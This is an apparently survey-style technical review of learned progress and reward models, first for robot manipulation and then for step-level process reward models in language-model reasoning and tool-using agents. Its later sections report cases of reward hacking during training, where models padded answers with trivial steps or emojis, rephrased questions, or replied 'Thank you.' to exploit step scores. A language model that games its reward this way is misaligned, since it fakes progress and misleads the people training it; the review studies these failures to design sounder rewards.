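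A training loss can also require the reward to rise. Naranjo-Campos, Victores and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Expert-Based Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take two states from one demonstration, with $s_j$ later than $s_i$, and minimise

$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,\alpha(t_j-t_i)\,-\,(r(s_j)-r(s_i))}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the share of the demonstration that has passed. The loss is large when the reward rises by less than $\alpha(t_j-t_i)$. With their α of 0.05, the reward only has to rise by 0.05 from the first state to the last. A second loss requires expert states to score higher than the robot's states, which stops the model from giving every state the same score.

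In simulations of a pendulum and of a robot reaching for a target, the resulting policies only matched the best earlier methods. The second loss pairs states at random, so it can require an expert's first state to score higher than a state in which the robot has almost finished. Like PROGRESSOR's correction, it therefore conflicts with real progress once the robot performs well. The reward can also still fall on new executions, because the first loss penalises falls only on the training demonstrations.

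### The elapsed-time shortcut

A model can meet these objectives on demonstrations without measuring progress on the task, as long as its input shows roughly how much time has passed. Suppose the drawer jams at 40% and the gripper keeps tugging at the handle. A model that tracks only time would still raise its score from 0 to 1. If the reward is the difference between successive scores, the robot would receive as much total reward as it would for opening the drawer.

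Single images can mislead in a similar way, because an attempt may look like a success without achieving anything. Liu and colleagues examined a run where a robot made window-opening movements in mid-air without touching the handle. Rank2Reward scored the attempt wrongly because it resembled a real success, and PROGRESSOR gave high rewards early in the attempt. In another run, a robot grasped a ball but never lifted it, and PROGRESSOR's reward levelled off near its maximum after the grasp. TimeRewarder separated the failed run from a successful one in both tasks, but one selected failure per task is too few to estimate an error rate.

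Frame order alone is enough to produce the shortcut in pretrained VLMs. Ma and colleagues found that VLMs shown a video in order tend to give scores that rise in a straight line, whatever the quality of the attempt. They suggest that training on ordered videos may have taught the models to rely on chronology. Their method, Generative Value Learning, shuffles every frame except the first, which stays in place to show where the task began, because many videos would otherwise make equal sense backwards. The VLM then scores the shuffled frames one at a time, with its earlier scores as context.

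They tested the effect of shuffling on six simulated tasks, using 1,000 attempts per task from a policy that succeeded about half the time. When the frames were in order, successes and failures had similar VOC distributions. Shuffling separated the two distributions. Classifying an attempt as successful if its VOC exceeded 0.5 was correct 71% of the time, or 75% when the prompt included a worked example. Asking the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded was correct 62% of the time. Shuffling therefore weakens the shortcut, but VOC still misclassifies many failures and successes.

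*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* compares several models on expert videos and on a trained policy's attempts. The paper's model, eVTA₀, predicts the chance of success instead of progress. Reversed VOC is positive when the score falls on a video played backwards. Kendall's τ here measures how reliably successful attempts score above failed ones, where 1 means perfect separation. Each pair of numbers gives the LIBERO result first and the Meta-World result second.

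| Model | VOC | Reversed VOC | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward (4B) | 0.71 and 0.79 | −0.58 and −0.81 | 0.20 and 0.14 |
| Generative Value Learning with GPT-5 | 0.74 and 0.64 | 0.48 and 0.35 | 0.31 and 0.39 |
| VLAC-8B, fine-tuned | 0.53 and 0.42 | 0.47 and 0.43 | 0.23 and 0.42 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.98 and 0.77 | 0.61 and 0.15 | 0.85 and 0.65 |
| eVTA₀ | 0.84 and 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.44 | 0.98 and 0.94 |

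TOPReward uses the probability that a VLM assigns to the task being complete as its reward. On Meta-World, its scores rose about as consistently when videos were played backwards as when they were played forwards, as they would if they tracked only elapsed time. VLAC trains on pairs in both directions and did about equally well on forward and reversed videos. It was still poor at separating successes from failures, so recognising backward motion is evidently not enough to recognise a failed attempt.

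eVTA₀ was also more accurate than Robometer at the end of an attempt. Its mean squared error was 0.06 on LIBERO and 0.04 on Meta-World, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 for the fine-tuned Robometer. Two features of the test favour eVTA₀, though. It learned from 1,600 attempts per benchmark by the same policies that produced the test attempts, while Robometer's fine-tuning used 400 expert demonstrations and 452 failures created by disturbing expert actions. The error is also measured against success, so a progress score of 0.7 for a failed attempt that got 70% of the way would count as a mistake.

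### Failed, reversed and compared runs

The easiest way to show a model what losing progress looks like is to reverse the frames of expert demonstrations. When Liu and colleagues removed the reversed pairs from training, policies did much worse at throwing a ball into a basket and pushing an object with a stick. Robots often fail to grasp the object in these tasks, and without the reversed pairs the model scored failed grasps as partial successes.

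*Event2Reward* points out that reversed video cannot show failure states missing from the original demonstration. It can show a drawer sliding shut, but not a cup on the floor if no expert ever dropped one. Reversal also gives contradictory labels when a task retraces its path, because similar frames appear on the way out and on the way back. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such back-and-forth movement is still a problem for their model.

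Robometer's comparisons between whole runs add real failures to the training data and require only a judgment of which run was better. On six sets of videos from unfamiliar scenes, Kendall's τ between its scores and the true quality of the runs was 0.655, compared with 0.292 for a version trained on progress alone. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures and reports 0.688 for its own model, whose last round of training used only progress labels but whose earlier training included labelled setbacks. Comparisons between runs are therefore effective for teaching a model to rank failures below successes, but apparently not necessary.

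A comparison between runs does not show when the worse one went wrong, so the model could lower the score of the correct first half of a failed run and still match the label. *Event2Reward* tests whether this matters by continuing to train one progress model in several ways and using each version to shape the rewards for four long LIBERO tasks. The table gives the success rate averaged over policy training, so faster learning also raises it.

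| Labels used in continued training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 19.6% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons between runs | 19.4% |
| Elapsed time and event relations | 36.7% |

The last two versions used the same additional runs. Switching off the loss for event relations in the last version, while keeping its data sampling, reduced average success to 19.1%. This is good evidence that the local labels caused the improvement, at least on these four tasks.

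### Marking where progress was lost

An event relation compares moments within one run. *Event2Reward* uses about 100,000 recordings of real robots. Annotators mark where progress stalls, where it is lost and where the robot recovers, without assigning percentages. Failure alone does not count as lost progress, and neither does a missed grasp, unless the robot was already holding the object. Working independently on a set of 8,146 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators agreed on the main category 88% of the time. Third parties reviewed the disagreements.

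For a loss followed by a recovery, let $p_a$ be the score before the loss, $p_r$ the score after the recovery and $m$ a margin. Each moment $t$ in between adds the penalty

$$\left[\max\left(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\right)\right]^2$$

Suppose a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, with scores of 0.60 before the drop and 0.65 after the recovery. With a margin of 0.1, the score while the cup is on the table has to be 0.50 or lower to avoid a penalty. A score of 0.58 would add a penalty of 0.0064. The two reference scores are held fixed, so the penalty lowers the score between them instead of raising the other two.

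A rule sets the margin, so the labels do not determine how far the score should fall. The direction is not yet reliable either, since only 54% of comparisons involving lost progress were correct in the ablation described earlier. However, adapting the model to a new task takes little labelling time. In the real-robot experiments, marking the events in five imperfect runs took about one minute per task.

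Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, need only one mark per retry, at the moment when the human operator begins to correct a mistake. Their method, ReTVL, assumes that the score should fall towards this moment and rise again after it. It samples pairs of frames near the mark and minimises

$$-\,e^{-d/\tau_w}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_+-V_-)/T}}$$

where $V_+$ is the score of the frame that should rank higher, $d$ is that frame's distance in time from the mark, and $\tau_w$ and $T$ are constants. The weight shrinks with distance because nobody has marked exactly where the mistake began. Successful runs keep their elapsed-time labels outside these periods.

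Qin and colleagues trained the model on 30 annotated runs for each of four real-robot tasks and tested it on 20 others. The VOC values in the table come from clean successful runs. The last two columns show how consistently scores before and after a retry exceeded scores during the retry.

| Model | VOC | Before above retry | After above retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
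| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer had the highest VOC but was the worst at detecting mistakes. Its score nearly always kept rising when the robot made mistakes, and a steadily rising score would produce the high values in the last column anyway. RECAP-Value, which learns from the number of steps left until success, is the fairest comparison for ReTVL because both started from the same pretrained model.

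Training on comparisons also worked better than training on exact values. When Qin and colleagues instead inserted dips into the target curve and trained the model to reproduce them, the value in the third column fell from 0.740 to 0.486. A likely reason is that someone has to make up the depth of each dip, whereas a comparison requires only the direction of the change.

They then used the scores to weight recorded actions in behaviour cloning. Average success over the four tasks was 41% with equal weights, 63% with RECAP-Value and 80% with ReTVL, with 20 trials per task. The average weight on actions that annotators had marked as bad was 0.54 with RECAP-Value and 0.11 with ReTVL.

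ReTVL assumes that a correction restores progress, which is not true if the correction fails or the operator is only exploring. An unmarked pause also keeps its elapsed-time labels, so the model may still learn to reward pausing. Qin and colleagues have not tested the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Stages and resets

Elapsed time is a poor label even for successful runs if the pace varies. If one operator grips a handle two seconds into a ten-second run and another does so after eight, the same image gets a target of 0.2 in one video and 0.8 in the other. Stage labels avoid this conflict by giving the end of each stage the same value in every run, but someone has to divide the recordings into stages.

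REDS and SARM both learn from demonstrations divided in this way. REDS infers the current stage by matching the video with text, and its training discourages falling scores. SARM predicts the stage and the progress within it separately. Cao and colleagues relay SARM's finding that REDS still produced mostly step-shaped scores, while SARM had a lower error on folding T-shirts. A step-shaped score may contain few false falls, but a reward based on changes in the score is almost zero between steps. SARM's stage classifier is specific to one task, so a task with different stages needs a new one. Stage boundaries also do not show whether something went wrong within a stage.

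Grana adds labels for such setbacks. Its model reads a list of subtasks in plain language, selects the unfinished one and estimates the progress within it. For $K$ subtasks, with $k$ of them complete and local progress $p$ on the next, total progress is

$$P = \frac{k+p}{K}$$

A robot assembling a model airplane in nine subtasks scores 6.5/9, or 0.72, when it has finished six and is halfway through the seventh, inserting a screw. If it drops the screw, its progress on that subtask resets to zero, but the score falls only to 6/9, or 0.67, because the finished subtasks, including attaching the wing, still count.

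Annotators mark the end of each subtask and any periods of clumsy or failed action. In a study of 100 runs, this marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, while assigning progress scores directly took 2.6. Reviewers accepted 90% of the annotations unchanged, compared with 76% of the direct scores.

Cao and colleagues tested the labels separately from their model by training Robometer on them. They measured how often Robometer's score fell and recovered around an annotated failure, and how often the score ranked a good moment above a poor one from the same subtask in another run. The second measure is needed because even random scores often fall and recover.

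| Labels used to train Robometer | Airplane, fall and recovery | Airplane, ranking | Car, fall and recovery | Car, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's original labels | 59.7% | 63.9% | 49.3% | 76.0% |
| Labels with subtasks and resets | 70.2% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 87.0% |

Choosing the wrong subtask can introduce another false fall in the reward. To limit the error, training sets local progress to 1 for any subtask that is already complete and to 0 for any that comes later. If the robot is at 6.5/9 and the model selects the previous subtask, the score is 6/9, an error of half a subtask. Selecting the one before that gives 5/9. On a model car it had not been trained on, Grana chose the correct subtask 69% of the time and had a typical error of 1.38 subtasks. Using GPT-6's choices, which were correct 87% of the time, reduced the error to 0.49. After training on 15 labelled runs of the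 car task, Grana chose correctly 95% of the time without GPT-6, with an error of 0.39.

The labels may also help when every new recording is a success. Cao and colleagues trained policies on 20 demonstrations and 12 successful robot runs, weighting the data either equally or by changes in Grana's score. The score-weighted policies succeeded in nine of 12 attempts at the airplane task and eight of 12 at the car task, compared with six and five for the equally weighted policies. These differences are too small to be conclusive. However, outcome labels could not have separated good actions from bad ones in the robot runs, because every run succeeded.

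The size of each fall in the score is still a convention. Dropping the screw erases all progress on that subtask, even if the screw lands within easy reach. The formula also assumes that earlier subtasks stay complete, so if the robot knocks the wing off, the score is right only if the model goes back to the wing subtask. Grana can use later frames when it scores a recording. The policy experiments used recordings, so they do not show how well Grana would score a robot as it moves.

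### Learning from outcomes alone

eVTA₀ is trained to predict success, so it needs no demonstrations or labels within a run, only the robot's own attempts and a record of which ones succeeded. At the last step, the target is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At every earlier step, the target is the next step's prediction from a slowly updated copy of the model, which is given one more frame.

If every robot that reaches D goes on to E, this training will remove the dip from the example trace. At first, D's target is E's score of 0.60, so D's score rises from 0.35. But C's target is D's old score, so C's score falls from 0.55 towards 0.35 before recovering. The error can spread backwards in this way for a while. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* proves that the predictions converge on the true success probabilities with unlimited data and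 exact fitting.

These probabilities apply to the policy that made the attempts. In the LIBERO training data, 56% of attempts succeeded, so a correct score should start near 0.56 on average and rise towards 1 in a successful run. As the policy improves, old predictions become too low. In tests on real robots, the researchers therefore updated the reward model with new attempts. The overall success rate rose by 20 to 26 percentage points over the initial policy, and was 8 to 12 points higher than with a fixed reward model trained on the same accumulated data.

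In simulation, policies trained on eVTA₀'s reward improved on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. On the long tasks, success rose by 10.8 points, while training with Robometer's reward lowered it by 13.8. However, shaping with Robometer's reward raised success on the same group of tasks in the *Event2Reward* experiments, so it is not harmful on long tasks in general. Both studies started from the robot policy π0.5, but they used different training algorithms, and the eVTA₀ study lists only one random seed.

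eVTA₀'s training could bring back false rises because the researchers give a failed attempt a target above 0 if a pretrained world model represents it as similar to a successful one. This helps when the robot only ran out of time. But a robot that opens the wrong drawer may also look close to success, and Luo and colleagues showed that training can make such failures more common.

### Trading false falls for false rises

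The table compares what each kind of training corrects with the error it may introduce. Some risks in the last column are inferred from how the method works, and nobody has measured how often they occur.

| Training | Error it reduces | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, frame ranking, monotonicity loss | False falls on clean successes | False rises during stalls and failures |
| Lower scores for the robot's own attempts | False rises on unfamiliar behaviour | False falls once the robot performs well |
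| Shuffled frames | False rises caused by frame order | False falls when frames look alike |
| Reversed frames | False rises when the robot undoes its work | False falls when a task retraces its path |
| Comparisons between whole runs | High scores for failed runs | False falls in the correct part of a failed run |
| Event relations and retry marks | False rises at mistakes | False falls when a harmless movement resembles a mistake |
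| Stage labels | Both errors when they come from uneven pace | Sudden jumps when the model picks the wrong stage |
| Resets within a stage | False rises after a failure | Falls that are too large after a small slip |
| Success probability | False rises in attempts that are likely to fail | False falls when the policy has improved since training |

The right balance between avoiding false rises and avoiding false falls depends on how the score is used. Reinforcement learning steers the policy towards false rises, so it needs labels from failures that the robot might learn to repeat. False falls matter more for planners that look only a few steps ahead and for behaviour cloning that discards actions with falling scores.

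ReTVL shows this trade-off most clearly within one model. The version with dips in its target curve had a VOC of 0.994 on clean runs and scored 0.486 on ranking the moments before a retry above the retry itself. Using comparisons near retries lowered VOC to 0.987 and raised the retry score to 0.740. Also removing the elapsed-time and outcome labels lowered VOC much further, to 0.929, but raised the retry score only slightly, to 0.789. Even the first change may have done more harm to the ordering than it seems, because small falls between neighbouring frames barely affect VOC.

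## Do step-by-step rewards for language models show the same problem?

Learned rewards for language models do give low scores to correct steps, but many of them more often give high scores to wrong ones. Developers can split a language model's answer to a mathematics problem into steps, for example at line breaks, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores the finished answer, but can also score an unfinished one by predicting whether it will end correctly. In this setting, a correct solution is the equivalent of an expert trajectory.

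### Correctness, chance of success and progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem and the steps written so far as the state, and the next step as the action. A step's score can measure whether the step is correct, the chance of reaching the right answer after it, or how much the step changes that chance. Suppose a model correctly adds the whole numbers from 1 to 20 in 60% of attempts. The table traces one correct solution, using invented chances of reaching the right answer.

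| Step | Write out the sum | Decide to add one number at a time | Reach 55 after ten numbers | Reach 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of success after the step | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Change in that chance | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.20 |

None of the three has to rise at every step. Correctness should stay level. The chance of success has to finish at 1, but it can fall along the way, as it does here when the model picks a valid method with many opportunities for error. The changes in that chance only have to add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.60 and 1. A drop at a correct step is therefore always an error in a correctness score, but not always in a success score. As with robots, the chance of success also depends on who finishes the task.

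### Estimating a step's value from samples

Human labels for every step are expensive. Many developers instead use Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step and the label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. With a true success rate $p$ and $K$ completions, the standard error of this share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

which is about 0.15 for $p = 0.75$ and $K = 8$. If two successive steps both have a true rate of 0.75, the second estimate will be lower than the first 39% of the time. Even if the second step raises the true rate to 0.85, its estimate will be lower 20% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many completions, and Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, point out that a ten-step solution already needs 80 of them at eight per step.

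Training a PRM on many similar steps partly averages out random errors like these, but not errors caused by the limits of the completing model.

A common shortcut is to label a step correct if at least one completion succeeds. If the true success rate is 0.75, all eight completions fail only once in about 65,000 cases, so this rule removes nearly all the false falls caused by sampling. But on a hard problem where the rate is 0.10, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the rule then labels a correct step as wrong. The rule can also label a mistaken step as correct. If the model recovers from the mistake in 20% of its completions, the chance of this is 83%.

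Ding and colleagues tested four completing models on solutions with human labels and found that the models' labels could place the first mistake too early or too late. The early placements were concentrated in problems that the completing model rarely solved. A stronger model often placed it too late, mainly in problems it usually solved, because it could repair the mistake.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared step labels based on eight completions with human labels. Accuracy was between 61% and 66.5% across the seven models used to generate completions, and neither more samples nor a more capable model removed the mismatch. They then had a second model reject completions that succeeded only by correcting the step being labelled. With the larger of the two models tested as judges, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%.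 This filter only removes undeserved credit, so it cannot fix the label of a correct step from which every completion failed.

Ding and colleagues adjust for a weak completing model by dividing its success rate from a step by its success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. If the model solves the problem 40% of the time from the start and 30% of the time from the step, the step's label is 0.75 instead of 0.30. They apply this adjustment only near the first step from which every completion fails.

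### How often reward models fault correct solutions

ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first mistake, if there was one. The table uses results from Xie and colleagues to show how often four models from 2024 and 2025 reported a mistake in a fully correct solution. The problems get harder from left to right, starting with school arithmetic and ending with olympiad mathematics.

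| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 1.0% | 27.8% | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 8.3% | 18.0% | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 3.6% | 9.6% | 14.5% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.8% | 23.4% | 41.6% | 34.4% |

All four models made this error more often on olympiad problems than on school arithmetic. The first two learned from unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B learned from filtered ones. Its lower error rates are consistent with Monte Carlo labels causing rewards to fall on correct steps, but it also had several times as much training data.

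*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps and marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. In the table, a model accepts a solution only if it accepts every step.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Fully correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
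| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 51.6% | 25.5% | 17.7% |

Small error rates per step add up over a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted almost 90% of correct steps but marked at least one step wrong in 44% of fully correct solutions. The figures in the last column are rough, because the percentages imply only 42 fully correct solutions for the first three models and 17 or 18 for the two PRMs.

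Most of the models were worse at judging wrong steps than correct ones. Weaker general-purpose models accepted almost every step, so their scores rarely fell on correct steps but were useless for finding mistakes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that accepting wrong steps is the worse error. When a PRM picks the best of many sampled answers, accepting wrong steps limits accuracy however many samples there are, while rejecting correct ones mainly increases the number of samples needed.

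### Tying neighbouring scores together

ORMs usually learn from comparisons between complete answers, which leave the scores of unfinished answers largely unconstrained. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, constrain them with the probabilities that a language model gives to its next token, a word or part of a word. If the score $r$ is the chance that an answer ends well, the score before a token is an average over all possible next tokens:

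$$r(y_{1:k-1}) = \sum_{y_k} P(y_k \mid y_{1:k-1})\, r(y_{1:k})$$

Here $y_{1:k}$ is the prefix of the first $k$ tokens. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a token with probability $p$ can change the correct score by at most $1-p$. A fall from 0.55 to 0.35 at a token with probability 0.95 must be an error, because the correct score can change by at most 0.05 there. The limit is much looser for a whole step. Twenty such tokens have a combined probability of 0.36, so the correct score could change by up to 0.64.

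The training method does not impose this limit directly. It gives every prefix the label of its complete answer, 1 if people preferred the answer and 0 if they rejected it. In a preferred answer, each pair of neighbouring prefixes adds the loss

$$-\,p_k\left[\hat r_k \log \hat r_{k-1} + \hat r_{k-1}\log \hat r_k\right]$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $\hat r_k$ is the score of the prefix that ends there, measured relative to the other answer. The factors outside the logarithms are held fixed. A high score therefore pulls up the scores next to it, most strongly where the next token was likely. This loss has a weight of 10%, and the usual comparison loss has the other 90%.

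On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.8% with 40,000 training examples and from 73.2% to 75.7% with 400,000. On mathematics problems, the share of selected answers that were correct also rose slightly, from 46.7% to 48.6% when one model generated the candidates and from 12.6% to 13.3% when another did. Policies trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers.

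Token probabilities explain little of the gain, since accuracy was still 75.2% without them, compared with 73.5% without the neighbours' scores. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often scores fell along correct answers, so it is unclear whether the method reduces false falls. It could cause some, because it gives the correct opening of a rejected answer the label 0.

### Sum, minimum or change

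In reinforcement learning, the effect of a false fall depends on how the step scores are combined. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that each score 0.9, and the model's chance of success before the first step was 0.5. The table compares three ways of combining the scores, with the scores read as chances of success in the last row.

| Total reward | Correct solution | Third step falsely scores 0.4 | Six needless steps added at 0.9 |
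|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3.6 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| Minimum score | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the changes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Adding up the step scores rewards padding, much as rewarding a robot at every step encourages it to stay in a high-scoring state. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added the scores from a process reward model to a reward of 5 for a correct answer. Six extra steps scoring 0.9 each therefore added more reward than a correct answer. The model learned to write many trivial steps, and some later steps were a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. A model trained only on whether the answer was correct scored 30.6%.

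Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so it penalises steps that score below the threshold and gives the rest no reward. "Delta" subtracts the next step's score from the current one, the opposite of a progress reward. The rewards from any step onwards then add up to that step's score plus the reward for a correct answer, so padding does not increase the total. Using both remedies raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than a percentage point above rewarding correct answers alone.

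**Minimum.** Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, instead let the worst step determine the return. If the worst step is number $w$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on scores from a process reward model (PRM), which rates each reasoning step, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. When they used the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and average accuracy fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by training step 80. When they used the minimum step score instead, average accuracy rose to 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training on checked answers.

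However, the minimum is more vulnerable than the sum to false falls. A correct solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 has a higher sum but a lower minimum than a wrong four-step solution that scores 0.5 throughout. Longer solutions also have more chances of a falsely low score, so the minimum may favour short ones.

Setlur and colleagues reward each step for how much it raises the chance of success, in addition to rewarding a correct answer. They estimate that chance by having a separate model, the prover, complete partial solutions. If the policy being trained were its own prover, adding the step rewards would lead to the same updates as rewarding only correct answers.

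The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises a model's success rate from 0.20 to 0.30. A prover that gets four attempts and keeps the best goes from 0.59 to 0.76, a larger gain. With 32 attempts, the prover succeeds almost every time from either point, so the gain nearly disappears.

This reward improved accuracy by 11 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and by 15 points for a 9-billion-parameter model, in both cases over 7 points more than an ORM did. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded a strong prover's chance of success itself, the models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so the useless step got a high reward.

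False falls can still harm training. In the last row of the table, the false score leaves the total at 0.4, but the third step gets −0.5 and the fourth +0.5. The update rule of Setlur and colleagues credits each change only to the step where it occurs, so training discourages the correct third step. Potential-based shaping also counts the later gain, so the two errors would cancel.

### Answers that become too short

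Training can also shorten answers until there is little left to score. One version of Cheng and colleagues' method compared each solution with the average reward per step of the others. This penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as a single very long step. Even with the minimum step reward and a better comparison, a model trained only on PRM scores began to exploit them at training step 270, with replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The PRM reads only the text up to the step it is scoring, so its score cannot reflect the absence of a solution afterwards. Providing correct answers for 10% of the problems prevented this and raised average accuracy to 53.3%.

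*ExpRL* (2026) reports a similar loss of steps. After training with process rewards and a length limit, many answers contained one step marker or none. Without the limit, the number of steps stayed much more varied, so process rewards alone were probably not the cause.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many step-reward designs on three model sizes and two datasets, and none provided a useful training signal. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a more cautious design that rewards good reasoning about code only if the final program is correct.

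### Where the parallel with robots breaks down

Two of the main causes of false falls in robotics, hidden objects and missing history, do not apply to a PRM for text, because it has no camera view to block and its input includes every earlier step. Researchers can also restart a language model from exactly the same step as often as they like, whereas a robot's surroundings have to be reset by hand or in simulation.

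Final answers are also often easy to check, which limits how far a bad step reward can mislead training. But a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and many proofs cannot be checked this way. More than three quarters of the solutions in *Hard2Verify* were for open-ended problems.

Perception errors also occur when the steps refer to an image. *Grounding the Score* (2026) found that many models judged steps more accurately when they were also given a check of what each step assumed about the image.

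### Agents that use tools

Language models that search the web, run commands or operate a computer are closer to robots, because some of their actions cannot be undone. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps by such agents as correct, neutral or wrong. In successful runs, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps were wrong and 2.6% to 6.7% were neutral, depending on the type of task. An accurate step score should therefore sometimes drop during a successful run, as a robot's progress score should after a real setback.

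Judging these steps is difficult. Two human experts agreed on 89.1% of them, while three leading models of the time matched the final labels on only 67% to 72%. Models tended to favour positive labels and often confused harmless exploration with mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also found that automatic judges agreed with people less about the process than about the outcome. It attributes this difference to process judgments being more subjective.

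*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of such errors by adding a reward for the run's outcome to each step's own reward. The outcome reward is 1 for success or −1 for failure, and the step's own reward is the average of three verdicts of 1 or −1. If all three verdicts on a correct step in a successful run are wrongly −1, the step's total reward is 0, which no step in a failed run can exceed.

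In a text-based household game, the judge's accuracy on individual steps was only 47% before training, no better than chance. Training on the combined reward still raised the agent's success rate from 39.0% to 51.1%, presumably in large part because of the outcome reward. When the judge was trained as well, its accuracy rose to 52.4% and the agent's success rate to 55.6%.
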